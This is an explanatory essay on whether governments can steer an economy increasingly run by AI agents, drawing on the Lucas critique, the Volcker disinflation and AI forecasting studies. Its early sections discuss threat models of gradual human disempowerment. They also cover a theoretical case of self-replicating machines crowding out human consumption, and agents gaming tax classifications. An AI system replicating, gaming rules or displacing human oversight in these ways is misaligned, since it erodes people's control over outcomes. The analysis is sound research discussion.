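# Can humans keep steering an economy increasingly run by AI agents? Evidence from past attempts at economic control

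## What steering an economy means, and what AI agents change

Governments in market economies steer mostly by changing the conditions under which other people decide what to buy, make and charge. A central bank raises its interest rate, a parliament taxes petrol, a regulator limits how much a bank may lend, or a court orders two firms to stop fixing prices. Each of these levers produces the result the authority wants through a chain of responses, which economists call transmission. When a central bank raises its rate, commercial banks charge more for loans, a builder who would have borrowed puts off a project, the electrician who would have worked on it spends less, and shops with fewer customers hesitate to raise their prices. Every step after the rate rise is taken by people and firms who respond because loans, wages and customers matter to them.

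An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, pricing or trading, towards a goal, using authority that a person or firm has delegated to it. If agents replace the builder or the shop, the chain may still work, but the central bank knows much less about how the software behaves. Some failures could be sudden, like a market crash, but much of the recent worry is about drift, a gradual movement of economic outcomes away from what people want that nobody chose. Steering power is the ability of human institutions to notice drift and change its course.

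This is a broader idea than restraining an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because they cannot cook. By this definition, a country could lose control of its food supply even if no AI system gained control of anything.

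### Advice and authority

A purchasing manager who asks a chatbot which supplier looks cheapest, and then places the order herself, has used a tool. If she gives the same model a budget and a login and lets it choose and place the orders, she has delegated authority, and she may learn what it bought only when the invoice arrives.

In the survey chapter *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms add to production. Developers have meanwhile moved towards agents that can take an instruction as loose as "turn this $100,000 into a million on a retail website" and work out the steps. In January 2025, OpenAI released an agent that operates a web browser, and in May it released one that carries out long software jobs.

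At the end of 2026, the economic decisions that software makes on its own still seem mostly narrow and frequent. Hadfield and Koh report that algorithms already drive prices on digital platforms. Algorithmic pricing reached German petrol stations in 2017. Trading programs buy and sell securities within limits that a firm sets in advance. Such programs can be far simpler than a language model, but firms still delegate decisions to them. Agents built on language models do broader tasks, such as comparing products and filling a basket, or writing and testing code. People still make the decisions that are rare, large or legally binding. Boards approve mergers, committees set interest rates, legislatures set taxes and voters replace legislatures. An AI agent generally cannot own property, so whatever it earns belongs to a person or company.

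How much authority has moved to AI is hard to express as one number. Counting users doesn't measure it, because a firm where every employee consults a chatbot may have delegated no decisions, while a firm whose only AI is a pricing program may have delegated every price it charges. Authority can also shift without anyone deciding to shift it. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it still formally makes the decisions, but in practice has delegated them to the AI.

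Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), point out that the first popular AI products made chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. This helps explain why delegation began there. Longer jobs take longer to check, but the pressure to deploy AI is no weaker when its work is hard to verify. If they are right, people will tend to give AI the most authority over the work they can check least.

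### Why economies have served people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of where this could lead. The outcome it describes does not require an AI system that lies, schemes or seeks power.

Economies and governments serve people tolerably well, partly because people influence them explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. The rest is a by-product of firms and governments needing people. Firms need workers, so they must pay them. Workers spend their wages, and firms that want the money have to make things workers like. Governments need taxes, staff and soldiers from the same population, so they can't demand too much of it. None of this depends on employers or ministers caring about anyone's welfare.

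When AI can do the work more cheaply, wages are affected first. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and finds that labour's share of national income falls towards zero. This need not mean lower wages, because total output grows so much. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce the worker's output. Kulveit would not rely heavily on a result like this. In his February 2026 essay, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, he complains that economists change a parameter or two and assume, without saying so, that the structure of society stays the same.

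When wages make up a smaller share of income, households buy a smaller share of what the economy produces. Governments also depend less on their citizens' consent. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens content, a problem already seen in some oil states, and strikes no longer stop much production.

Two further steps make the process worse over time. AI systems may pursue their institutions' targets more powerfully than human staff do, which would widen any gap between those targets and people's interests. Problems in one part of society also spread to others, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

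*Gradual disempowerment*, by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation focused on large global problems, describes what the middle of the process might look like. A corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the AI's strategy was far better for the business. The board can still vote however it likes, but overriding the AI now loses shareholders money.

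Dependence of this kind is not yet permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves that term for cases where people have lost both practical influence and every realistic means of restoring it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted AI progress, and if progress stalled while people still did half the work, much of the old support would remain.

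### Ownership, votes and time

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that human wages will disappear but denies that the rest of the argument follows, because people will still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners. If they do earn wages, competition should push their pay down to running costs, since anyone can copy the systems, and governments could tax those wages at more than 50% anyway. Davidson expects wealth to become concentrated in a few hands, which worries him, but he sees this as some humans gaining power over others rather than humanity losing power.

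Kulveit replied in the comments below the essay that shares and tax revenue are claims a state has to enforce, so people would depend more on the state once they no longer had wages. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do today, when everything already depends on enforcement. A reply on Kulveit's behalf gave the example of a pensioner, who might starve if she lost the pension she lives on, whereas someone who can still work would not starve if she lost her savings.

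Kulveit's other example was the British tax office, which still collects revenue in the name of His Majesty, although the king now has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. Another commenter thought this a poor precedent for power slipping away quietly, because Charles I was executed and James II deposed before later monarchs gave up power peacefully. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, put the case more cautiously in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He imagines a small group of human owners who produce nothing and decide nothing, in a machine economy perhaps hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. He is not sure their property rights would hold. He also grants that keeping humans alive would be very cheap, and that it might happen.

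*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment: "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." Davidson makes a related point about the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems are aligned, meaning that the systems do what their owners want, these people will have truthful advisers to warn them of disempowerment, and little reason to let it happen.

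Kulveit responded by asking whom the AI systems are aligned to. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, its officials end up merely approving the systems' decisions. If they serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Another participant on Kulveit's side added that leaders may see the danger and still agree to let an AI system inherit their domain in return for a hundred years of wealth and power. Each leader who accepts makes it harder for the others to refuse.

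Davidson's remaining objection is that people can watch, study and respond to gradual problems with AI's help, so he would leave most of the work until the problems start. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A critic in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of the paper, asked for one concrete story in which each step is believable, and especially for an explanation of how the shareholders lose their purchasing power.

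Davidson seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether the owners themselves lose out. The mechanism explains why a state might neglect people it no longer needs, but gives much less reason to expect it to turn against the people who run it. That offers little reassurance to anyone who lives on wages. Much then depends on redistribution, regulation and a late response to visible trouble, which all assume that a tax, a statute or a court order still changes what the economy does.

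### A shopper and her agent

Drift can begin on a smaller scale, even while everyone keeps their property and vote. Hadfield and Koh consider an AI agent that buys things for its owner. Nobody can write down every preference over every product, just as no contract covers every event, so the agent works from an incomplete picture. A more capable agent doesn't necessarily solve this, because it is still limited by what it has been able to learn about its owner. The owner ends up with a different mix of goods than she would have chosen, and market prices can be distorted too.

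Suppose Nadia's household spends $100 a week on vegetables and ready meals, which each cost $1 a portion. Her satisfaction follows a textbook formula, the square root of the product of the two quantities. An even split is best, and gives √(50 × 50) = 50. Her agent has learned from her past clicks, many of them made late in the evening when she was tired, and it buys 20 portions of vegetables and 80 ready meals. That gives √(20 × 80) = 40. She could have reached the same satisfaction with $80 by choosing 40 of each herself.

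Suppose the same agent shops for all 100 households in a town where everyone has Nadia's tastes and budget, and where 5,000 portions of each food arrive every week. The agents spend $8,000 on ready meals, so the price that clears the shelves is $1.60. They spend $2,000 on vegetables, so the price of a portion falls to 40 cents. No household is worse off yet, because at these prices $80 buys 50 ready meals and $20 buys 50 portions of vegetables, which is what everyone ate before. But a grower would conclude from these prices that the town values a ready meal four times as much as a portion of vegetables, when residents value them equally. Growers cut back and meal factories expand. If either food costs $1 a portion to produce, the town ends up with 2,000 portions of vegetables, 8,000 ready meals, both prices back at $1, and every household at 40.

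Agents' mistakes don't change prices if they cancel out. If half the agents lean towards ready meals and the other half lean equally far towards vegetables, total spending is $5,000 on each food and both prices stay at $1, although every household still gets a poor basket. Hadfield and Koh give the general conditions: each buyer must be too small to move the price, and the agents' errors must be independent and average out to zero. The errors would not meet this condition if the agents shared a bias towards certain marketplaces, or if a seller had learned to manipulate them. Millions of agents built on the same few models might well share a bias.

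How bad this could get is an open question. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which distorted buying lowers market prices, and consumers can gain overall despite the mistakes. They also cite a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. If faithful machines cannot be perfectly distinguished in the market from mutants that multiply faster, the mutants take over in every stable outcome and human consumption falls to zero. Like the town example, both models are theoretical and do not measure a real market.

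### Five tests of steering power

According to Chin and colleagues, anyone in control must be able to set and reset goals, sense what is happening, decide and intervene, with enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. The parts they work through must also act toward roughly the same goals. For a central bank, regulator, court or legislature facing an economy of AI agents, these requirements amount to five practical tests. An institution can pass each test to a greater or lesser degree, and the result depends on whose control is being assessed, since a government may still control inflation while tenants lose any control over their rents.

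To steer an economy, people must be able to see when it drifts. In Nadia's town, price statistics would show something odd only during the weeks when ready meals cost $1.60. Once production has adjusted, prices, total spending and the number of portions sold are all exactly what they were. To detect the change, somebody would have to ask people whether they liked their dinner. Catalini and colleagues expect this problem to spread. In their model, the cost of having an agent do a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time. As the gap between the two widens, more output scores well on whatever gets measured but goes unchecked. They warn that using AI to check AI may not solve this, because the two may share blind spots. Their model gives a reason to expect the gap but doesn't measure its size.

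A policy has to influence whoever makes the decision. A health warning on ready meals might sway Nadia, but it won't affect what her agent buys unless someone has set the agent up to consider it. A fine on the company that supplies the agent is more effective, if someone there knows how to change what the agent buys.

The correction must then still work after the agents adapt to it. Suppose the town taxes ready meals and the agents do respond, by ordering meal kits that the tax code classes as vegetables. The revenue forecast would be wrong, because it was based on last year's shopping, when there was no tax to avoid. This is an example of the Lucas critique, which says that relationships in past data can break when policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy. American inflation from the 1960s to the 1980s made the critique famous. People and firms have always adjusted to policy,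 but agents could do it within hours, and all in the same way.

An authority's intervention must take effect before the harm compounds. When an outcome reinforces its own cause, as when falling prices trigger automatic selling that lowers prices further, the damage can be done in minutes. The flash crash of May 2010 was over long before any legislature could have met. Slow drift leaves more time, as Davidson says, but the time is still limited, because a grower who has sold the farm won't come back when the town wants local vegetables again.

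Someone must also be able and willing to use the lever, and the harm from using it must be bearable. Ability requires legal power and staff who understand the system well enough to change it. Willingness is harder to secure because it depends on what stops working in the meantime. If the town's shops, its deliveries and the council's own purchasing all run through the same agents, suspending them for a week to correct the bias would empty the shelves, and councillors would have to defend causing a shortage to fix a less serious problem.

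## American inflation from the 1960s to the 1980s, and the Lucas critique

The failure of the Phillips curve made the Lucas critique famous. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips compared British unemployment with the growth of money wages from 1861 to 1957, and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. When workers are scarce, employers have to offer higher wages, and they recover some of the cost by raising prices.

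Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States, with price inflation in place of wage growth, and called it a menu. By their rough estimate, the country could have stable prices with 5 or 6% unemployment, or 3% unemployment with 4 or 5% inflation. They warned that the curve might move over time, but this warning got less attention than the menu. Through the 1960s, unemployment and inflation roughly followed the curve. Tax cuts and then spending on the Vietnam War raised demand, unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, and inflation rose from 1% to 5.5%.

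### What Friedman and Phelps predicted

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, working separately in 1967 and 1968, argued that higher inflation could not keep unemployment low for long. Firms hire more when the prices of what they sell rise faster than the wages they have agreed to pay, and this happens only if inflation is higher than people expected when they set those wages. At the next round of pay talks, workers ask for enough to cover the higher inflation, and firms lose the reason for the extra hiring. Unemployment returns to what Friedman called its natural rate, which depends on how the labour market works and has little to do with inflation. A government that wants to keep unemployment lower has to surprise people again with even higher inflation.

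Suppose inflation equals expected inflation plus 0.5 × (6 − unemployment), with all rates in per cent, so the natural rate of unemployment is 6%. If people expect 2% inflation and the government holds unemployment at 4%, inflation is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3%. If unemployment stays at 4% and people expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's, inflation rises to 4% the next year and 5% the year after. An economist who had studied only years when everyone expected 2% would have correctly reported that 4% unemployment went with 3% inflation, but the government would be wrong to think it could have that combination every year.

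The outcome depends on how fast people learn. If they revise their expectations every month, inflation climbs by a point a month and reaches 14% by the end of the first year. If they work out what the government is doing and adapt at once, expected inflation always equals actual inflation, and the equation balances only when unemployment is 6%. The government can then still choose an inflation rate of 2% or 20%, but neither will bring unemployment down to 4%.

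The American figures from the 1970s look much more like this than like the menu. In 1963 unemployment averaged 5.7% and inflation was a little over 1%. In 1979 unemployment was almost the same, at 5.8%, but inflation was 11.3%. In 1975 both were above 8%.

Supply shocks also contributed. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, food prices jumped, and shocks of this kind can raise inflation and unemployment together whatever people expect. Many Keynesian economists thought they explained most of the stagflation of the 1970s. But inflation had already reached 5.5% by 1969 and stayed high in the recession that followed, well before the oil embargo. The oil shocks probably explain much of why inflation peaked so high, and expectations probably explain why it settled at a higher level after each peak.

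### The argument of Lucas

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas broadened the dispute over the Phillips curve into an objection to a whole way of giving policy advice. The Friedman–Phelps argument motivated him, according to the Uneasy Money blog post *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), which also notes that he didn't regard his main point as entirely new.

The large forecasting models of the time had the form

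y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y describes the economy, x is policy, ε is random events and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a new policy, they put a different x into the equation and kept the same θ. But θ is a summary of what households and firms decided to do, and they made those decisions with some view of how policy would behave. If policy follows a rule with settings λ, then θ depends on λ. A new rule therefore changes the economy twice, once directly through x and once because people change their behaviour, and the standard method counts only the direct effect. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models."

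Lucas accepted that the models forecast well. As long as policy follows its usual pattern, the models' parameters, θ, change slowly, and forecasters can correct for the changes as they go. But he argued that the models' forecasting success was not evidence of what a new policy would do.

Lucas's example of a tax credit for firms that buy machinery shows how large the error can be. Firms buy somewhat more machinery if they think the credit is permanent, but they rush to buy if they think it will end next year. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and machines that lose 15% of their value a year, Lucas calculated that a short-lived credit could raise the stock of machinery firms want by about seven times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. The ratio was 4.5 for a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. Delays in ordering and delivery would shrink these ratios,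 but the usual method assumed that the credit was permanent and could easily have been wrong by a factor of several.

To explain the Phillips curve, Lucas imagined sellers who each see the price of their own product but not the general price level. A baker who finds she can charge more for bread has to guess whether people want more bread or all prices are rising, and she should bake more only in the first case. Her best guess is that a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of any surprise in her price reflects demand for bread, where τ² is how much individual prices vary relative to each other and σ² is how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two are equal, she treats half of a surprise as real demand. If the government then creates surprise inflation so often that σ² becomes nine times τ², she treats a tenth of it as real demand, and her output responds a fifth as much as before. Surprise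 inflation therefore raises output less the more the government uses it, even though she still can't tell in any given month what the government is doing. This is much like Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control.

Lucas claimed only that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy if both understand the policy in the same way. His argument doesn't require people to have unusual foresight. He thought no model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions, so a government that wants to predict how citizens will react has to tell them what it is going to do.

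### The Volcker disinflation

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in August 1979, when consumer prices were almost 12% higher than a year earlier. On 6 October he announced that the Fed would restrict the growth of bank reserves and let interest rates rise or fall as a result. The federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans, rose from an average of about 11% in August 1979 to more than 17% in April 1980.

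The Fed then wavered. The economy shrank in the spring of 1980, partly because the Carter administration had imposed credit controls. By July the Fed had let the federal funds rate fall to about 9%, though inflation was still 13%. It tightened again in the autumn, and the rate averaged about 19% in January 1981 and again in June.

Mortgage rates passed 18% in October 1981. Builders started about 1.1 million homes in 1982, down from 2 million in 1978. Unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982, the highest since the Depression. Inflation fell from an average of 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983.

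In 1978 the economist Arthur Okun surveyed the existing models and found that, on average, they predicted a loss of 10% of a year's output for each point that inflation was lowered. The actual loss seems to have been much smaller. Laurence Ball later estimated it at about 1.8% of a year's output per point, and Gregory Mankiw's textbook puts it at 2.8%. The two estimates use different dates and measures of inflation, but both imply a total loss of 15 to 20% of one year's output.

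That is still a great deal, probably because investors doubted that low inflation would last. The yield on a ten-year Treasury bond depends partly on what investors expect inflation to be over the decade. In June 1984, with inflation at about 4%, ten-year bonds still yielded more than 13%. Compensation for risk and heavy government borrowing explain some of the gap, but evidently not all of it. The reversal of 1980 probably added to investors' doubts.

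Volcker's policy worked anyway, because it didn't depend on people believing the Fed would stick to it. A builder who thought the Fed would give up within months still could not sell a house to someone facing an 18% mortgage. The Fed did, however, have to be able to keep going through the worst unemployment in forty years. Builders mailed it pieces of lumber in protest, and members of Congress called for Volcker's removal, but President Reagan reappointed him in 1983.

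### Sargent and the value of being believed

Suppose that, in the earlier example, people now expect 5% inflation and the government wants 2%. If people expect each year's inflation to match last year's, the government can hold unemployment at 8% for three years, and inflation will fall to 4%, then 3%, then 2%. It could also reach 2% in one year with 12% unemployment. But if everyone believes that inflation will be 2%, the equation gives 2% inflation with unemployment at 6%, so no extra unemployment is needed. If expected inflation falls only halfway, to 3.5%, reaching 2% in one year requires 9% unemployment.

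Thomas Sargent thought history offered examples of high inflation ending with little loss of output or jobs. In *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (1982) he studied Austria, Hungary, Poland and Germany in the early 1920s. In October 1923, German prices were doubling every few days. The government then created a new currency, capped what the bank issuing it could lend to the state, and dismissed large numbers of civil servants. Prices stopped rising within weeks, and Sargent found that output and employment rose afterwards. In Austria, however, unemployment increased considerably. He argued that people had expected inflation because they saw their government printing money to pay its bills and sensibly assumed it would continue, not because they were used to rising prices. When the government changed how it paid its bills, they had a reason to expect lower inflation.

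Because people pay attention to what the government is likely to do, they defeat policies that depend on surprising them, but they can also make it possible for a credible policy to lower inflation with little unemployment.

An American chairman was unlikely to repeat the German result. In a hyperinflation nobody signs a three-year wage agreement in local money, so few old contracts are still in force when prices stop rising. In the United States around 1980, many union contracts ran for three years, and a worker whose contract promised 9% kept getting 9% whether or not she believed Volcker would bring inflation down. Sargent himself doubted that the policy of the early 1980s was credible, because the government was running large deficits while the central bank restricted money growth.

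Governments also have a motive to break their word. Once people expect 2% inflation, the government in the example can again get 4% unemployment by letting inflation rise to 3%. People who see this coming won't expect 2%. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in 1977, and it became a standard argument for handing interest rates to an independent central bank with a published inflation target. Such a bank becomes credible partly by giving up the option of surprising people with higher inflation. New Zealand adopted this arrangement at the end of the 1980s.

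AI agents could make inflation either harder or easier to control. Markus Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton, has argued that the Lucas critique applies doubly to AI agents. But speed also helps an authority that follows through on its announcements. If pricing and pay software simply extrapolated from last month's inflation, unemployment in the example would have to stay at 8% for three months instead of three years, even though the software does not respond to the central bank's promises. Slow contracts would reduce the gain, and the 0.5 in the equation would probably change too, but there would still be a gain if the software set most prices.

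AI agents may not learn quickly. Shi (2025), in *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?*, put an agent that learns by trial and error into a simulated economy and, without warning, raised the growth of the money supply from zero to 1% a day, which made cash lose value fast. An agent that fully understood the new policy would have cut its cash holdings by about 90%. After some 60 simulated years, the learning agents had cut theirs by only 22 to 25%. They were optimising for consumption, and the ideal level of consumption was only 0.3% lower after the change, so they got little signal that anything was wrong. Shi's agents are much simpler than a modern language model, but the experiment illustrates how an agent can fail to adapt when a change barely affects its goal.

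### Looking for the critique in the data

If Lucas was right, equations that economists estimated before Volcker should have stopped working after him. Economists tested this over the following decades and found a less dramatic change than the theory predicted.

*Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) compared two kinds of small model on American data from 1966 to 1997. Backward-looking models, the kind Lucas criticized, predict inflation and output from their own past values and past interest rates. Forward-looking models also include what people expect to happen, and economists built them partly to answer Lucas. When Estrella and Fuhrer split the data at the 1979 policy change, they detected no significant change in the backward-looking model. The forward-looking models did change significantly, and in the simplest version, the probability of so large a shift arising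 by chance was less than one in ten million.

This is stronger evidence against a particular set of forward-looking models than against the Lucas critique. The simplest of those models fitted so badly that its predictions of inflation moved in the opposite direction to actual inflation. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the break date from the data instead of fixing it at 1979, the backward-looking model also showed signs of instability.

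Glenn Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, offered an explanation for the missing breaks. He simulated economies in which the critique was true by design, because people were forward-looking and the central bank's rule changed halfway through by about as much as the Fed's had. He then estimated a backward-looking model on the simulated data and ran a standard test for a break. The median detection rate was 6%, barely above the test's false-alarm rate of about 5% when nothing has changed. The model's estimates had shifted, but too little to matter much to a policymaker.

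This reassurance is limited because Rudebusch's analysis left out two of the main things that people think went wrong in the 1970s. Under the rules economists had estimated for that decade, interest rates rose by less than inflation, which makes a model like his unstable, so he adjusted the rules until the model was stable. He also left out changes in the inflation target. In *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, Surico and Lubik (2010) used a model that allows for a central bank whose response to inflation is too weak. They found that the shift in the Fed's rule changed both the estimated relationships and the size of the random errors around them. They argued that earlier tests missed the change in the relationships because those tests ignored the change in the errors.

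Jesper Lindé had reached a similar conclusion in 2001. In his simulations the critique mattered a good deal, but a common test failed to detect it in samples as short as the ones economists have. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's model reproduced actual business cycles poorly and that it represented policy by the money supply, when the Fed mostly sets interest rates. These are fair objections to the size of Lindé's effect, but they do little to show that the tests are reliable.

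The studies suggest that an old model can remain reliable after a moderate change in policy but should not be trusted after a large one. The threshold depends on how strongly people respond. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose from 16% to 45%. If AI agents reacted to interest rates more strongly than the people they replaced, a rule change that was harmless in the past might not be harmless now.

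### Predicting a new rule from old surprises

Central banks still have to choose between policies, so they need some way to predict the effects of a rule nobody has tried. One approach is to consider only small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an argument from earlier work that a modest departure from normal policy may be safe to analyse with past data, because the public would take a long time to realise that anything had changed. Once the departures become systematic, people notice and adjust. Software that monitors every central bank decision would presumably detect a change sooner, so this approach would work in fewer cases.

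*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) improves on an older method that a central bank could use to estimate how a rise in costs would have affected the economy under a stricter rule. The older method takes the measured effect of a surprise interest rate change and adds a new surprise every quarter, so that the rate follows the path the stricter rule would have produced. This treats people as surprised every quarter, but under the stricter rule they would have expected the whole path.

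McKay and Wolf instead combine several kinds of past policy surprise, applying them all at the start. Some of these surprises moved interest rates briefly, and others were news of changes further ahead. With the right mixture, people expect the new path from the first day, just as they would under the new rule. The calculation then avoids the Lucas critique, provided that the effects of policy are proportional to its size and that people respond only to the expected path of interest rates, not the reason for it.

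In principle the method needs a separate surprise for every future period, but McKay and Wolf had only two good series of surprises. They used these to estimate how a fall in investment would have unfolded under five other policies. They could reproduce four of the policies quite accurately, but not a fixed interest rate.

The method would not have helped the policymakers of the 1960s. McKay and Wolf say it is less suited to permanent changes such as a new inflation target, and the menu offered a permanently higher inflation rate. Their second condition also rules out models in which people infer what the central bank knows from its decisions. More important for AI, the private sector's behaviour must have stayed the same over the period the data cover. Every surprise in their two series occurred when people made most economic decisions, so a central bank facing AI agents would need to collect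 data on new surprises.

### AI forecasting models

A sufficiently powerful model might get round this problem by working out from data alone how an economy reacts to policy. *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, published in late 2025 by Alex Imas and the newsletter Arpitrage, tests this idea on a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The transformer was trained on data generated from a textbook model of the economy, then used to predict the effects of policy under settings it had not seen. It usually got the direction and rough size of the effect right, but it got the path over time wrong, with too much overshooting and swinging back. On the forecasting task, a traditional statistical model's average squared error was about ten times the transformer's, so its typical error was roughly three times as large.

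The newsletter whymacro, in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, pointed out that the transformer had received the simulated economy's settings and the shocks that hit it, which no real forecaster knows. The test settings also came from the same range as the training settings. When the researcher Apoorva Lal moved the test settings further outside that range, the transformer performed worse. Arpitrage and Imas responded with a version that received only economic outcomes and beat a standard statistical filter. whymacro thought this comparison showed little, since the filter had only one history to learn from.

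Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested the question more directly by training several models under one policy rule and then changing the rule. The results depended on how far the new rule moved the economy from the conditions seen in training. In one simulated economy, the central bank became much tougher on inflation, which kept the economy calmer and closer to those conditions. The transformer's error was only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 is roughly a normal fluctuation. In another, a change to government spending moved the economy into unfamiliar conditions, and the transformer's error was 2.9, compared with 0.7 for a simple linear model. The more flexible models fitted familiar conditions closely, but nothing constrained their predictions outside them.

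Xu cut the transformer's error on the spending test to 0.3 by training it on simulated data from many different policy rules. As Xu acknowledges, that data covered the range of rules in the test, so the model was no longer predicting outside the range it had trained on. The data also came from a theory of how people respond to policy, and if that theory is wrong, the transformer will learn its mistakes.

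Chib and Tan (2025), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, train a transformer on simulated data for a different reason. Quarterly economic records rarely contain more than a few hundred observations. According to whymacro, about 90% of the training data came from a standard economic model. The transformer did well at predicting that interest rates near zero would stay there. It then predicted severe deflation with high confidence just before the largest inflation surge since the 1980s.

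*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) takes the overall structure of the economy from economic theory and uses AI to learn how households behave. It cites the Lucas critique as one reason for not learning the whole economy from data. Its forecasts of American output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the actual figures, although sudden turning points like the pandemic were harder to predict. The AI learns by imitating what real households did under the policies of the time, and Lucas expected that behaviour to change when policy changes.

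## Interest rates during the AI investment boom

In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate for the first time in more than three years (CBS News, *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*, 2026). At the end of October it kept the rate at 3.75–4%, about a fifth of the level Volcker reached in 1981. Meanwhile, American companies were spending heavily on data centres and chips, hoping for returns far above the cost of a loan, and many investors concluded that a slightly higher rate would hardly affect this spending. The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, disagreed, telling reporters that "interest rates get in the cracks" (Estrada, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's warning to AI investors*, 2026).

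### How a rate rise reaches prices

Few borrowers outside banking pay the federal funds rate, but investors use it to work out what other loans should cost. The yield on a ten-year bond depends on what they expect short-term rates to average over the decade, plus some extra for risk, so a rise that everybody expected may not move the yield at all. Surprises do move it. The economist Kenneth Kuttner estimated in 2001 that when the Fed set its rate one percentage point higher than expected, the ten-year yield rose by about a third of a point that day. He and Ben Bernanke later found that a surprise cut of a quarter of a point raised American share prices by about 1%.

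Share prices react to interest rates partly because a higher rate makes distant profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $61 now if investors require a return of 5% a year, and $56 if they require 6%. The same change takes only about 1% off the value of next year's profit. This should make an AI company that expects to earn most of its money in the 2030s more sensitive to interest rates than a supermarket.

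Spending takes longer to respond. A builder finishes the houses already under construction, and a firm with a fixed-rate loan pays the same interest until it refinances. Weaker spending then slows hiring and pay, and most firms slow their price increases only after that. In 2013, Tomas Havranek and Marek Rusnak pooled 67 studies of this process. On average, a one-percentage-point rise in the policy rate lowered the price level by at most 0.9%, and that maximum effect came after 29 months. By that average, the rise of September 2026 will have its full effect on prices in early 2029.

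Estimates of the effect on output vary more. In the studies that Valerie Ramey surveyed in 2016, the largest fall in output after a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates ranged from less than 1% to more than 4%, usually within one to two years. The effect is hard to isolate partly because central banks raise rates when they already expect the economy to overheat, and the conditions that prompt a rise also affect output. All these estimates come from periods when people made nearly all economic decisions.

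AI could change the later steps in either direction. Simone Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed and New York University, sets out how in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (2026). Using a standard model, he writes inflation as

π = λχ·y + λ(w + τ − a) + β·(expected inflation)

where y is how far output exceeds its sustainable level, χ is how much firms' costs rise when they produce more, and λ is how strongly firms pass higher costs on to customers. The other terms are the cost of inputs (w), frictions in the markets for them (τ) and productivity (a). A higher interest rate works mainly by lowering y. Suppose λχ is 0.2, so that cutting output by 1% lowers inflation by 0.2 points. If better scheduling software lets firms expand without overtime and bottlenecks, χ might halve, and the central bank would have to give up 2% of output for the same fall in inflation. If AI makes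 firms dependent on scarce chips and specialists, χ rises and each point of lost output buys more.

It is also hard to know whether a rate of 4% is high. Economists compare it with the neutral rate, which neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. Fed governor Lisa Cook thinks AI investment may have raised the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level. In *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel* (2026), she adds that it could fall again once the productivity gains arrive, or if AI shifts income towards people who are already well off. A rate held at 4% for five years could therefore go from mildly stimulating the economy to substantially restraining it.

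### Mortgages and graphics chips

Interest makes up much less of the cost of something that wears out quickly. A family that borrows $400,000 for thirty years pays about $2,400 a month at 6% and about $2,660 at 7%, or 11% more. For a company that borrows $30,000 for a server and repays the loan over four years, the same rate increase raises the monthly payment from $705 to $718, or 2%. If the company also expects the server to earn back its price in two years, the extra $13 a month won't stop it from buying the server.

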